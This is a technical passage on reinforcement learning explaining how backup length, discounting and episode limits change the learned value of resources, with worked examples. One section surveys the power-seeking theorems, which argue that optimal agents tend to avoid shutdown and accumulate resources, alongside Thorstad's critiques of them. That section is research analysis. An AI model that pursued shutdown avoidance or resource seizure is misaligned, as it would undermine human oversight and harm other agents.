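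Several papers describe drawbacks of longer backups. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that with recorded data, it is unclear which policy an n-step value describes. Suppose half of the recorded trips go from the key to the door and the other half wander off and never come back. A five-step return gives the key an average value of 5, which is correct for the policy that produced the recordings. One-step Q-learning on the same data can reach 10, because taking the maximum at the fork selects the branch to the door. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) describes how fixed-length backups make long-range estimates steadier but obscure critical short-range decisions. Longer returns are also noisier, and *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) aims to suppress the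 targets that vary most.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the ordinary TD update and adds a constraint between distant states. The best possible value of a state must be at least the reward earned along a recorded path from it plus the best possible value of the state where that path ends. One recorded trip from the key to the door is enough to show that the key state is worth at least 10, and a recording of someone wandering off does not lower the estimate. The method outperformed one-step and n-step learning across robot movement and manipulation tasks. Its weakness is that a single lucky trip can push an estimate too high in a random environment, because the inequality holds only on average. Even so, the method matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level tested.

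Nidadala and Guthi (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a learner that sees only short segments of each episode may be unable to tell the best policy from a bad one, even with unlimited data. In one example, the agent chooses left or right at the start, walks down a long shared corridor, and receives a reward of 1 at the end only if it went left. Segments that begin after the choice and stop before the reward look the same whichever way the agent went. In another example, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 per step but triggers a large penalty after the segment ends. With segments of length 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy policy receives 11 in the segment the learner sees and −89 overall, while the patient policy receives 0.

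The proofs are sound for learners of that kind, but the n-step methods above add the estimated value of the state at the end of each segment. That estimate can carry information from beyond the segment, provided the state records the earlier choice. When the state includes the key, the value of opening the door can still reach the moment the key is picked up, even across many segments. The objection applies in full if training cuts off the return without adding the final estimate, or if the state leaves out the key.

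### Rules that pay one another

Money gets its worth from what someone will later give for it, so an agent that starts with no theory of trade has to learn that worth backwards from consumption. Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent (1990), in *Money as a Medium of Exchange*, simulated such agents in a model economy designed by the economists Kiyotaki and Wright. The economy has three goods and three types of agent. Type 1 enjoys only good 1 but produces good 2, type 2 enjoys only good 2 but produces good 3, and type 3 enjoys only good 3 but produces good 1. No two agents each produce what the other enjoys, so direct barter cannot satisfy them both. Each agent can store one unit of one good, which reduces its utility least for good 1 and most for good 3. In every period, the agents meet in random pairs and trade only if both agree.

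The agents choose by means of a *classifier system*, a list of if–then rules such as "if I hold good 3 and my partner holds good 1, trade". Each rule has a strength, and among the rules that fit the situation the strongest one decides. The winning rule then pays a fraction of its strength to the rule that brought about the situation. A rule for consuming pays the trading rule that obtained the good, and a trading rule pays the consumption rule of the period before. Only consumption brings utility from outside. Simplified, the winning rule's strength S changes by

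(1/τ) × [outside payoff + payment received − (1 + b)S]

where τ counts the rule's wins and b is the fraction it bids. This is close to a TD update with a learning rate of 1/τ: a rule's strength moves towards what it earns directly plus a share of the strength of the rule that acts next.

In the basic economy, with 50 agents of each type, good 1 became the medium of exchange. Type 2 agents traded good 3 for it, although it gave them no utility, and later traded it for good 2. After 1,000 periods, they held good 1 about half the time, as in the theoretical equilibrium.

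| Rule of the type 2 agents | Strength after 1,000 periods |
|---|---|
| Consume good 2 | 49.04 |
| Trade away good 1 when the partner has good 2 | 4.86 |
| Keep good 1 instead of consuming it | 0.0089 |
| Accept good 1 in exchange for good 3 | 0.002 |

Storage costs and the fractional payments leave the rule that accepts money with almost no strength. The agent still follows it because no competing rule is stronger. An agent can therefore act as if it values money even when the rule's strength is tiny, so that strength alone doesn't show how important money is to the agent.

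In another economy, Marimon and colleagues added good 0, which nobody could consume and which had no storage cost, and gave 48 of the 150 agents a unit of it at the start. Types 1 and 2 learned to accept it for what they held and to spend it on the good they wanted. They report remarkably fast convergence to the equilibrium with this fiat money. That seems a little overstated, because by period 1,250 type 3 agents with good 1 mostly refused good 0 and held it 21% of the time, against a predicted 38%.

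The agents did worse when the right decision required more patience. When the utility from consumption is raised from 100 to 500, theory predicts that type 1 agents will accept good 3, the most expensive to store, and hold it until they can trade it for good 1. In the simulation they did accept good 3, but then consumed it, which gave them no utility. Their consumption rules were too general to distinguish between the goods, so the rule for accepting good 3 never received credit for the good's later usefulness.

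### Tokens and juice

Animals also work for objects that they can only exchange later. Burk, Taswell and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Motivation to Earn Symbolic Reinforcers*, studied five rhesus monkeys that chose between pairs of images. Each of four images had a 75% chance of adding or removing one or two tokens and otherwise changed nothing. Every four to six trials, the monkeys received one drop of juice per token and started again from zero. After 108 completed trials, four new images replaced the old ones.

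In a model of monkeys that exchange tokens for juice, the state consists of the number of tokens, the number of trials since the last exchange, the stage of the current trial and how often the monkey has seen the pair of images. Juice is the only reward. The value of a state rises with the number of tokens and as the exchange gets closer. The exception is when the monkey has no tokens. The value of its state then starts to fall once an exchange becomes possible, because the monkey may get no juice and have to begin a new round.

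When the modelled value was higher, the monkeys fixed their gaze on the starting point faster, chose an image faster, and were less likely to abort the trial after seeing the images. All three relationships had p = 0.0312 across the group, the smallest value the test can produce with five animals, which means that the effect had the same direction in every monkey. Averaging out the number of tokens weakened the relationships most but did not remove them, so behaviour tracked more than the token count. The monkeys were also slower, on average, to start a trial just after drinking their juice, when they had no tokens left. The researchers argue that juice alone would have made them fastest at that point.

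This supports the idea that a token's value depends on the state around it, but it does not show how the monkeys learned that value. Burk and colleagues computed the state values by *value iteration*, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state of a known model until the values stop changing, here after about 100 rounds. They fitted the model's expectations about the images to each monkey's choices, but they did not simulate learning the value of tokens by trial and error, and they say it is unclear how juice gives tokens their value. TD learning and Monte Carlo learning can both reach the same values in a task like this, but they differ in the order in which states gain value. Under TD(0), value spreads back from the reward one step at a time. Detecting that order would require observing monkeys as they first learn what a token is for, but in this experiment the exchange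 of tokens for juice stayed the same throughout.

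## How does the discount factor change a resource's learned value?

The fourteen trips to the door used a discount factor of γ = 1, so the length of the walk did not affect the value the key finally reached. With γ below 1, a key far from its door loses most of its value. Designers usually fix γ before training starts, so their choice partly determines the value an agent learns for a resource.

### The effective horizon

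A reward of 1 on every step from now on has a discounted sum of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) repeats the common rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. The cut-off is gradual. For this agent, delaying a reward by another 100 steps leaves it with 37% of its weight, and delaying it by another 500 steps leaves it with 0.7%.

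Suppose a key pays 10 on the hundredth step from now, so that its value is 10γ⁹⁹.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.0003 |
| 0.977 | 43 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.70 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9.06 |

An agent that can have either a reward of 1 now or a key that leads to a reward of 10 after 99 steps should take the key only if 10γ⁹⁹ is more than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.977. At γ = 0.97 the key is worth 0.49, so the agent takes the 1 and gives up 9 points of undiscounted reward. More training won't change this choice, because 0.49 is the correct value at that γ.

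A resource's learned value also depends on the length of a step. If a designer makes the agent act ten times as often, the same walk takes 1,000 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the key's value falls from 3.70 to 0.0004. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, a paper on controlling a type of rocket engine, avoids this by fixing the horizon in physical time and deriving γ from it. For the key, this raises γ to 0.999 and brings the value back to 3.68. The drawback is that many more actions could be responsible for each reward.

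Raising the discount factor γ can lower the value of a choice if its delayed benefit is followed by a cost. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch resembles a loan, and its value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 0 at γ = 1. The agent should go right when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, and left otherwise.

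### Money that grows

A key loses value with every step of delay, but some resources grow while the agent holds them. Suppose money grows by a fraction g each step, and the agent can spend it all at any time for a reward equal to the amount. Spending a dollar now yields 1. Spending it one step later yields 1 + g, discounted once, so waiting is better when

γ(1 + g) > 1

With growth of 2% a step, the threshold is γ = 1/1.02, or about 0.980. At γ = 0.97, the product of γ and the growth factor is 0.9894, so the agent should spend at once. At γ = 0.99, the product is 1.0098, so the agent should hold. Raising γ by 0.02 therefore changes the best policy from spending immediately to never spending.

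If there is no final step, the second agent has no best time to spend. Spending after 100 steps is worth 2.65 per dollar, and each further step of waiting adds almost 1%, so the value of the money has no finite limit. But an agent that waits forever receives nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that returns are finite when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, but here the rewards are unbounded because the money keeps growing.

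Q-learning would show this as an estimate that never settles. If every dollar starts with an estimated value of 1, each full round of exact updates multiplies the estimate by 1.0098, giving 2.65 after 100 rounds and 131 after 500. A critic that evaluates a fixed policy may still reach a finite answer. If the agent spends everything with probability p on each step, a dollar is worth

p / [1 − (1 − p)γ(1 + g)]

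as long as the denominator is positive. At γ = 0.99, this gives 1.10 for an agent that spends with probability 0.1, and about 34 for one that spends with probability 0.01. Below about 0.0097 the value is infinite. As an agent learns to wait, its own increasing patience can thus push up the critic's estimate of money without any change in what money buys.

An agent can usefully spend only so much money, and this limit makes the value finite again. Suppose the limit is $1,000. An agent that starts with $100 at γ = 0.99 should wait 116 steps before spending, and its $100 is worth 310. An extra dollar adds about 1.57 when the agent holds $100, but only about 0.71 when it holds $500. The second figure is below 1, even though spending a dollar immediately yields 1, because the agent will reach the limit anyway and the extra dollar only gets it there sooner. A final step also makes the value finite,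 as the next section explains.

### Why train with a lower γ than the task implies?

The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that deep reinforcement learning is generally much more stable with γ below 1, even when the task's objective has no discounting and so corresponds to γ = 1.

Part of the reason is that distant rewards add variance, as Jensen noted. If each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the discounted return has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 at γ = 0.9, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22.4 at 0.999. Bootstrapping errors also build up less when γ is lower. If every estimate is 0.1 above its one-step target, the total error settles at 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1, 10 and 100 for the same values of γ.

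Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured the effect on 15 simulated robot tasks that never end. They trained four standard algorithms with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, and compared how far each agent's average reward exceeded that of random behaviour. The higher γ gave worse results in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although some of the differences were tiny. The losses were largest for a humanoid robot learning to walk, at 42% to 75%. The main exception was a swimming robot, on which two algorithms improved about eightfold. The 1,000-step horizon that γ = 0.999 provides can evidently help, but these algorithms usually couldn't benefit from it.

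A lower γ also helps when data are scarce. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that it acts as a form of *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps a learner from fitting accidents in its data. They prove that TD(0) with a reduced discount γ makes exactly the same updates as TD(0) with the task's own discount γₑ, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled and the learner pays a penalty of

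λV(s)², with λ = (γₑ − γ)/(2γ)

on every state it updates. Take γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9. The penalty weight is then 0.05 and rewards grow by a factor of 1.1. At the door with the key, the estimate settles where 11 − V − 0.1V = 0, which gives 10. One step earlier it settles where 0.99 × 10 − V − 0.1V = 0, which gives 9. These are the values that γ = 0.9 produces directly.

The penalty applies once per visit, so it has little effect on the estimates for states that are rare in the data. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help most when the data cover all states about equally, and they found this in experiments on thousands of small random grid worlds. A lower γ also helped more when there was less data and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. In simulated robot tasks, which they scored without a discount, values of γ around 0.99 were best with 200,000 steps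 of experience, and lower values were generally better with less. An ordinary penalty on the size of the critic's parameters did about as well as lowering γ in the grid worlds.

*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another interpretation of the discount factor, for agents that plan with a model learned from data. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 leads to the same policy as assuming that the agent lands in a random state on about 9% of steps. Such an agent has little reason to fetch a key for a distant door, because it expects to be somewhere else by the time it could use the key. The assumed 9% stays the same however much data the agent has seen, although a cautious statistician would lower it as data came in.

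Jiang and colleagues (2015) put the gain and the loss into one formula, which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reproduces. With a true discount γ, a lower planning discount γ′, a largest reward R and n samples of each transition, the loss from planning in the learned model is at most

(γ − γ′)R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ′)] + 2R/(1 − γ′)² × √(L/2n)

where L is a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the problem. The first part is the cost of ignoring the distant future. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 raises it from 0 to 90R, when no policy can earn more than 100R. The second part is the cost of having limited data, and its leading factor falls from 20,000R to 200R. This is a worst-case bound, so the numbers are far too pessimistic for most tasks, but it explains why the best planning discount rises as data accumulate.

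Discounting reduces the learned value of resources that pay off late. If every estimate is 0.1 above its target, the error for a key 500 steps from its door falls from 50 without discounting to 9.9 at γ = 0.99. But the key's correct value falls from 10 to 0.066, so the error rises from five times that value to 150 times. The critic's estimates become more accurate in absolute terms, but the key's value becomes harder to detect. Discounting would be a clear improvement for a key five steps from its door in a task that continues long afterwards, because it would reduce the error far more than the key's value.

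*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) says that lowering γ is not feasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), which trained agents to adjust the settings of a search algorithm, found that larger discount factors made long-range planning easier but learning less stable. How close γ needs to be to 1 depends on the error the designer will accept. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers tasks that give a reward of 1 for success at the end and may end early. To keep the discounted value within ξ of the true chance of success over at most H steps, γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H) is enough. For an error of 0.05 over 100 steps, a γ of about 0.9995 is enough. If every episode has the same fixed length, the discount shrinks all such rewards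 equally and doesn't affect which policy is best.

### Average reward instead of a discount

In a task that never ends, an agent can instead maximise its average reward per step. Suppose the corridor task restarts each time the agent opens the door. Each round takes 100 steps, including 40 to fetch the key, and earns the agent a reward of 10, or 0.1 per step. If the agent starts a round with the key, it saves 40 steps, so the key is worth 40 × 0.1 = 4.

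The formal version subtracts the average reward from each future reward instead of discounting it. The expected sum of these differences is the state's *differential value*, and the TD error becomes r − r̄ + V(s′) − V(s), where r̄ is the estimated average reward. Each step of delay then reduces the value by a fixed 0.1 instead of a percentage. With a discount, the key's marginal worth approaches 4 only as γ approaches 1.

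| Method | Value at the start without the key | Value with the key | Marginal worth of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| γ = 0.99 | 5.83 | 8.72 | 2.89 |
| γ = 0.999 | 95.1 | 99.0 | 3.88 |
| Average reward | 0 (reference point) | 4 | 4 |

The row for γ = 0.999 also illustrates why Wan and colleagues' agents did so badly at that setting. Discounted values in a continuing task include a constant, r̄/(1 − γ), which is 100 here. It doesn't affect any choice because it is the same in every state. But a neural network has to learn the values 95.1 and 99.0 accurately enough to preserve the difference of 3.9 between them, and a 3% error in either could remove most of the key's apparent worth.

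*Reward centering* removes much of that constant by subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward while keeping the discount. In the corridor, exact centering would turn 95.1 and 99.0 into −4.9 and −1.0. Wan and colleagues found that it improved or preserved the performance of every algorithm they tested. Results still got worse as γ approached 1, but much less sharply. This suggests that the large constant accounts for much, but not all, of the difficulty with high discount factors.

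Other researchers drop the discount. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) argues that discounting is often a poor fit for continuing tasks, because raising γ towards 1 to compensate makes learning slow and potentially unstable. *EVAL* (2025) and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) both introduce average-reward algorithms and cite earlier studies in which such methods outperformed discounted ones on simulated robots. Those studies mostly used tasks such as running, where reward arrives constantly, so they provide little evidence about resources that rarely lead to reward.

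Under the average-reward method, a reward that comes only once has no effect on the long-run average. A key that opens a single chest and is then useless doesn't change the average, although it still raises the differential value. The method also doesn't solve the problem of growing money. If the agent gets a new dollar each time it spends, holding each dollar for k steps earns 1.02ᵏ/k per step, which also grows without limit as k increases.

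### Learning with several discount factors

The best γ varies between tasks, and sometimes within one. Samiei and colleagues tested ten discount factors in grid worlds where an agent collects 40 rewards from two clusters. The best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the clusters were compact and about 32 when they were spread out. It was also longer when rewards were scarcer. In tasks with a large reward that disappears after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps. The agent's state included only its position and direction, not which rewards it had collected, so the exact figures may not apply to agents that track what they hold.

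An agent can avoid choosing a single discount factor by training several critics at once, each with a different one. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) did this to imitate people and animals, who seem to give a reward delayed by t a weight of 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and then slowly, and a weighted mixture of exponential discount curves can reproduce it. They also found, to their surprise, that training the extra critics often improved a strong game-playing agent even when it didn't use the hyperbolic weights.

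Critics with different discount factors can together distinguish between resources that a single critic values equally. A value of 3.70 at γ = 0.99 could come from a reward of 10 on the hundredth step or a reward of 3.70 right away. A second critic at γ = 0.999 would estimate 9.06 in the first case and 3.70 in the second. When there is only one reward ahead, two accurate critics are enough to work out its size and delay.

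The agent still has to combine these values into a decision. Samiei and colleagues trained a small network to weight the critics according to the state, and tested it on three tasks in succession. Its returns were close to those of the best single discount factor for each task. In the task with the disappearing reward, five runs settled on poorly suited discount factors, though the agent collected the large reward in every run. *AdaGamma* (2026) instead learns one discount factor that varies with the state. People may plan to wait for a larger reward and then change their minds when the smaller one is close. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that a mixture of critics cannot reproduce such reversals because it produces a fixed policy.

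### What the power-seeking theorems prove

So far the reward function has been known, and only the discount has varied. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions in a given environment are best under most of the reward functions an agent could have. They define the *power* of a state as its value to an agent that acts optimally, averaged over a range of reward functions and rescaled to a per-step figure. States in which the agent has money tend to have high power, because money helps with many goals.

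Turner and colleagues argue by swapping rewards between states. Suppose going left leads to one final state, going right leads to a choice of two, and the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Going right is best in four of the six possible orders. More generally, if the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, every ordering that favours left has a matching one that favours right. They prove that under this condition the action that preserves more options is optimal at least as often as the other, for every discount factor.

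The copy must also match in timing. If going right takes one extra step and γ = 0.5, the delay halves the rewards on the right, so going right is best in only two of the six orders. Once γ exceeds two-thirds, it is best in four again. This theorem often doesn't apply to resources, because they usually take time to acquire. A second group of theorems covers more environments but assumes that the agent maximises average reward, the limit as γ approaches 1, where a delay at the start no longer matters. Such agents tend to end up where more final states or repeating cycles are available, and to avoid any particular final state, including being shut down.

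Discounting also limits how much power a resource can add if the agent can easily get it back. Turner and colleagues show that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their power differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, picking up a key adds at most 0.01 to the agent's power if the agent can pick it up or put it down in one step. An action that leads to more power can still be optimal for fewer reward functions than the alternative. In one of their examples, an action leads to a state with power of 3/4 instead of 2/3, but is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

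The claim closest to the subject of money and compute is Turner and colleagues' conjecture that when γ is near 1, optimal policies tend to seek power by accumulating resources, to the detriment of other agents. They caution that real tasks are often only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers don't choose reward functions at random.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using these theorems as evidence that AI systems will disempower humanity. He distinguishes between a resource being useful for many goals, agents pursuing it, and agents pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. He thinks the theorems mostly concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that little argument supports the further claim that agents will seize resources.

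He also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers could neutralise the threat this way, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, and counting them is a poor guide to behaviour. The second seems more plausible, and the same applies to resources. A shop that stocks a hat in a thousand colours adds a thousand uses for money to the count, but makes money barely more valuable to an agent that only wants a hat.

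Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so counting the rearranged versions of those values that would favour something else doesn't show how it will behave. Conclusions about likely agents would require knowing which values training tends to produce, and the model includes neither training nor the learning of values. I find this the strongest of the three objections. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results from optimal policies to many other decision procedures, which answers the complaint that real agents are not optimal. But it still counts parameter settings, and training may make some far more likely than others.

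The theorems compare optimal policies across many reward functions, whereas a critic estimates value for one reward function from limited experience, usually under the agent's current policy. The theorems therefore don't apply directly to learned estimates. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, fetching the key can be optimal because its value of 0.0003 is greater than zero, but a critic with an error of 0.1 could easily rank it below standing still.

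## How does episode length change a resource's learned value?

Discounting gradually shrinks more distant rewards, while the end of an episode removes all the rewards that would have come after it. Suppose a tool lets an agent earn a reward of 1 on every step, the episode lasts 25 steps, and there is no discounting. The tool is worth 25 at the start, 24 one step later and 1 at the last step. Its value falls only because the agent has less time left to use it.

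### When a purchase stops paying

Write k for the number of steps left, counting the present one. If the agent can use the tool as soon as it buys it, and earns nothing without it, a purchase at cost c pays when

k > c

If the tool costs 10, the agent should buy it on any of the first 15 steps. Buying it on the 16th step would break even, and buying it later would be a net loss. If fetching the tool takes d steps, the condition becomes k − d > c.

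With a discount, the tool is worth (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), so the agent needs more steps to recover the same cost. At γ = 0.9, a tool that costs 8 is worth more than its cost only if at least 16 steps remain, compared with 9 without a discount. A tool that costs 10 is never worth its cost, however long the episode.

A fixed end also gives growing money a finite value. If a dollar grows by 2% a step and γ = 0.99, the agent in a 25-step episode should hold it until the last step and then spend it. The dollar is worth (1.02 × 0.99)²⁴, or about 1.26, at the start, and nothing after the episode ends.

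To follow this plan, the agent has to know which step is the last. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to two states. In the first, the agent can wait for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second is a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every further step. An agent that knows the time waits until the last step and then jumps. In any episode longer than one step, an agent that doesn't know the time does best by never jumping.

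### One tool, three estimates

In this case, the critic's input no longer includes the time step. The agent holds the tool from the first step, and γ = 1. The input is the same at all 25 steps, so the critic has a single estimate V for all of them.

A Monte Carlo learner sees a return of 25 from the first step, 24 from the second and so on down to 1. If it averages the returns from every step, its estimate settles at

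(25 + 24 + … + 1)/25 = 13

(A variant that counts only the first visit to each state in an episode would give 25.)

TD(0) settles somewhere else. On each of the first 24 steps, its target is 1 + V, so the TD error is always 1. On the last step there is no next state, the target is 1, and the error is 1 − V. The estimate stops drifting when the errors cancel over an episode, which means 24 + (1 − V) = 0 and V = 25. The same result comes from averaging the targets:

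V = 1 + (24/25)V

This is the Bellman equation for a different task, in which every step has a 1-in-25 chance of being the last. In that task, an agent can expect 25 more steps no matter how many it has already taken. In the real task, an estimate of 25 is correct at the first step but too high at every later one, by 24 at the last. Hiding the clock from the agent has the same effect on the estimate as a discount factor of 0.96.

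The two methods disagree because Monte Carlo learning averages the observed returns, while TD(0) assumes the next state contains everything needed to predict later rewards. That assumption fails when the state leaves out the time, but longer backups rely on it less. With n-step returns, the estimate settles at 25 − (n − 1)/2, which is 23 for n = 5 and 13, the Monte Carlo figure, for n = 25.

The third estimate comes from treating step 25 as a pause in a task that continues. The critic then bootstraps on every step, including the last. With γ = 0.99,

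V = 1 + 0.99V

and V = 100. With γ = 1 this equation has no solution, and the estimate rises without limit.

| Method | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, step 25 is the end | 13 | 12.0 |
| TD(0), step 25 is the end | 25 | 20.2 |
| TD(0), step 25 is a pause | no finite value | 100 |
| True value at the first step, if step 25 is the end | 25 | 22.2 |
| True value at the last step, if step 25 is the end | 1 | 1 |

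These differences can change what an agent buys. Suppose the tool now costs 15, so it is worth buying only in the first ten steps. An agent that compares this price with an undiscounted estimate of 13 never buys the tool. With an estimate of 25, it buys at any step, even the last, when it loses 14.

The estimate also depends on when the agent usually gets the tool. If it always gets the tool with 10 steps left, the episode ends on one in ten of the steps with the tool, and TD(0) settles at 10. Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent chance of a time-out changes with the agent's behaviour, which makes old data misleading. If a replay memory holds equal numbers of episodes with 10 and 25 steps of tool use, TD(0) settles at 17.5, rather than the 10 or 25 it would reach on either kind alone.

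The actor's learning also suffers. At V = 25, each of the first 24 steps has a TD error of +1, and the last has an error of −24. An actor that learns from these errors gets a small positive update for almost every action and a large negative one for whatever it happened to do last. This may average out over many episodes, but it adds a lot of noise.

### A real end or a convenient stop

Whether 100 is a gross overestimate or exactly right depends on why the episode stops. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a widely used library of training tasks, distinguishes two cases. *Termination* means that the agent has reached a state that ends the task, such as success or failure, so no more reward is possible. *Truncation* means that the task could have continued but the experimenter stopped it. Reaching a time limit counts as termination if the limit is part of the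 task, as in a game with a final whistle, and otherwise as truncation.

One example is a race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the agent has no reason to avoid a crash just beyond the line. If it is treated as a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower. Leftover fuel is worth nothing at a termination, so the agent should burn it if that makes the car faster, but at a truncation the fuel keeps the value of the laps it could still power.

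Experimenters truncate episodes because an agent that wanders in circles would otherwise never stop, and because frequent restarts give it more varied experience. A common mistake is to treat these stops as real ends, which sets the value of the final state to 0. Pardo and colleagues tested this mistake and the opposite one, in which an agent faces a real deadline but cannot see it.

Pardo and colleagues' grid world has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite one. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. When the agent can't observe the remaining time, Q-learning assigns positive value to squares from which it cannot reach a goal before the episode ends. By the paper's formula, a square four moves from the larger goal would have a value of about 12, although the best the agent can do there is stay put for 0. The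 agent therefore set off for the nearest goal even when it had too little time. When it could observe the remaining time, it went only if it could arrive. When Pardo and colleagues instead treated the three-step limit as a truncation and bootstrapped from the last state, the agent learned to head for the larger goal from everywhere, which is the best policy without a deadline.

They then gave PPO the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, and its performance and stability improved significantly. With γ = 1, the version without this input often failed badly. On a task of balancing a pole for up to 1,000 steps, the critic that received the remaining time learned that value falls as time runs out, while the ordinary critic learned a constant, like the single estimate for the tool. A one-legged robot that received the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before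 step 300, because falling over no longer reduced its reward.

For tasks without a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues trained the same robot in episodes of only 200 steps and bootstrapped at each cut-off. The robot could then hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. A grid-world agent learned much worse as its replay memory grew, but with correct bootstrapping the size of the memory made almost no difference. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later reported significant gains from the same change on simulated walking tasks, especially for two robots that often reach the time limit.

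These results are good evidence that the distinction matters, although ignoring it is not always harmful. Pardo and colleagues note that agents without a clock often do fairly well. The time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or another part of the state, such as the distance covered, may reveal the time.

The amount of a resource can also track elapsed time, which can distort the resource's learned value. Suppose the agent with the tool also gains one useless coin on every step. The number of coins then shows how many steps have passed, so the critic can predict the remaining reward perfectly by subtracting 1 for each coin. Each coin would appear to have a marginal value of −1 rather than 0.

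### What training software does now

Older versions of Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, sent the training program a single "done" signal for every kind of ending. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users treated all endings alike. In July 2022, only one of the first four results for "DQN tutorial" on Google got the distinction right. The library now sends two separate signals, and Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct target for a value estimate as

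r + γ × (1 − terminated) × V(s′)

where "terminated" is 1 at a real end and 0 otherwise. A program that puts the old "done" signal in its place makes the tool's value fall from 100 to 20.2.

Other libraries use the same rule. In Stable Baselines3, a collection of training algorithms, the *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm* adds γ times the estimated value of the final observation to the last reward whenever a time limit cuts off an episode. According to the documentation page *RL Algorithms*, the library's algorithms that learn from stored experience handle time limits by default. Training programs often store episodes end to end, so the next state in memory after a cut-off belongs to a new episode. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for graphics processors, shows that the program therefore has to obtain the value of the real final state separately and prevent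 the new episode's TD errors from affecting the old one.

Libraries and users still sometimes treat truncation as termination. MatthewCWeston (2026) reported in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* that RLlib, another large library, did so in some settings. A reviewer then ran a ten-step task that gives a reward of 1 per step, with γ = 0.99. The first state had a target of 9.56 in complete episodes, but 5.85 in an episode that the software cut after six steps. Adding the discounted value of the missing four steps would have made the two targets equal. In a forum post, *Migrating from StableBaselines3, not able to reproduce results*, a user described marking a step limit as a termination in their own task, after which the value function "completely collapse[d]".

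Handling time limits correctly made performance worse in at least one reported case. *MountainCar v0 Regression Investigation* describes DQN solving a hill-climbing task again after a developer turned this handling off. The result comes from one group of training settings, so it may depend more on those settings than on the principle.

Monte Carlo learners can't use the correction in its pure form, because it puts an estimate into the target. They can instead let episodes run on past the nominal limit, as *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does. If rewards are at most r_max and the episode runs m extra steps, the missing part of any return from before the limit is at most

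r_max × γᵐ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, a 25-step episode needs 459 extra steps to bring the learned value within 1 of the tool's true value of 100. Correcting the value by lengthening the episode therefore takes many extra steps when γ is close to 1.

In robotics, the same error can make a working policy look poor. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes critics that learn from recorded attempts and assume that any attempt that ran out of time would never have succeeded. This assumption also makes the learned values of resources too low. If a robot has picked up the right tool and is halfway through the job when the recording stops, the critic learns that having the tool led to failure.

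### Values that depend on the time left

When the deadline is part of the task, the simplest fix is to add time to the state. Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* include a wrapper that adds the number of steps taken. That is enough if every episode has the same length. If lengths vary, the agent needs the number of steps left. With time in the state, a table has a separate entry for the tool at each step, and both TD(0) and Monte Carlo learning converge to the correct values, which fall from 25 to 1.

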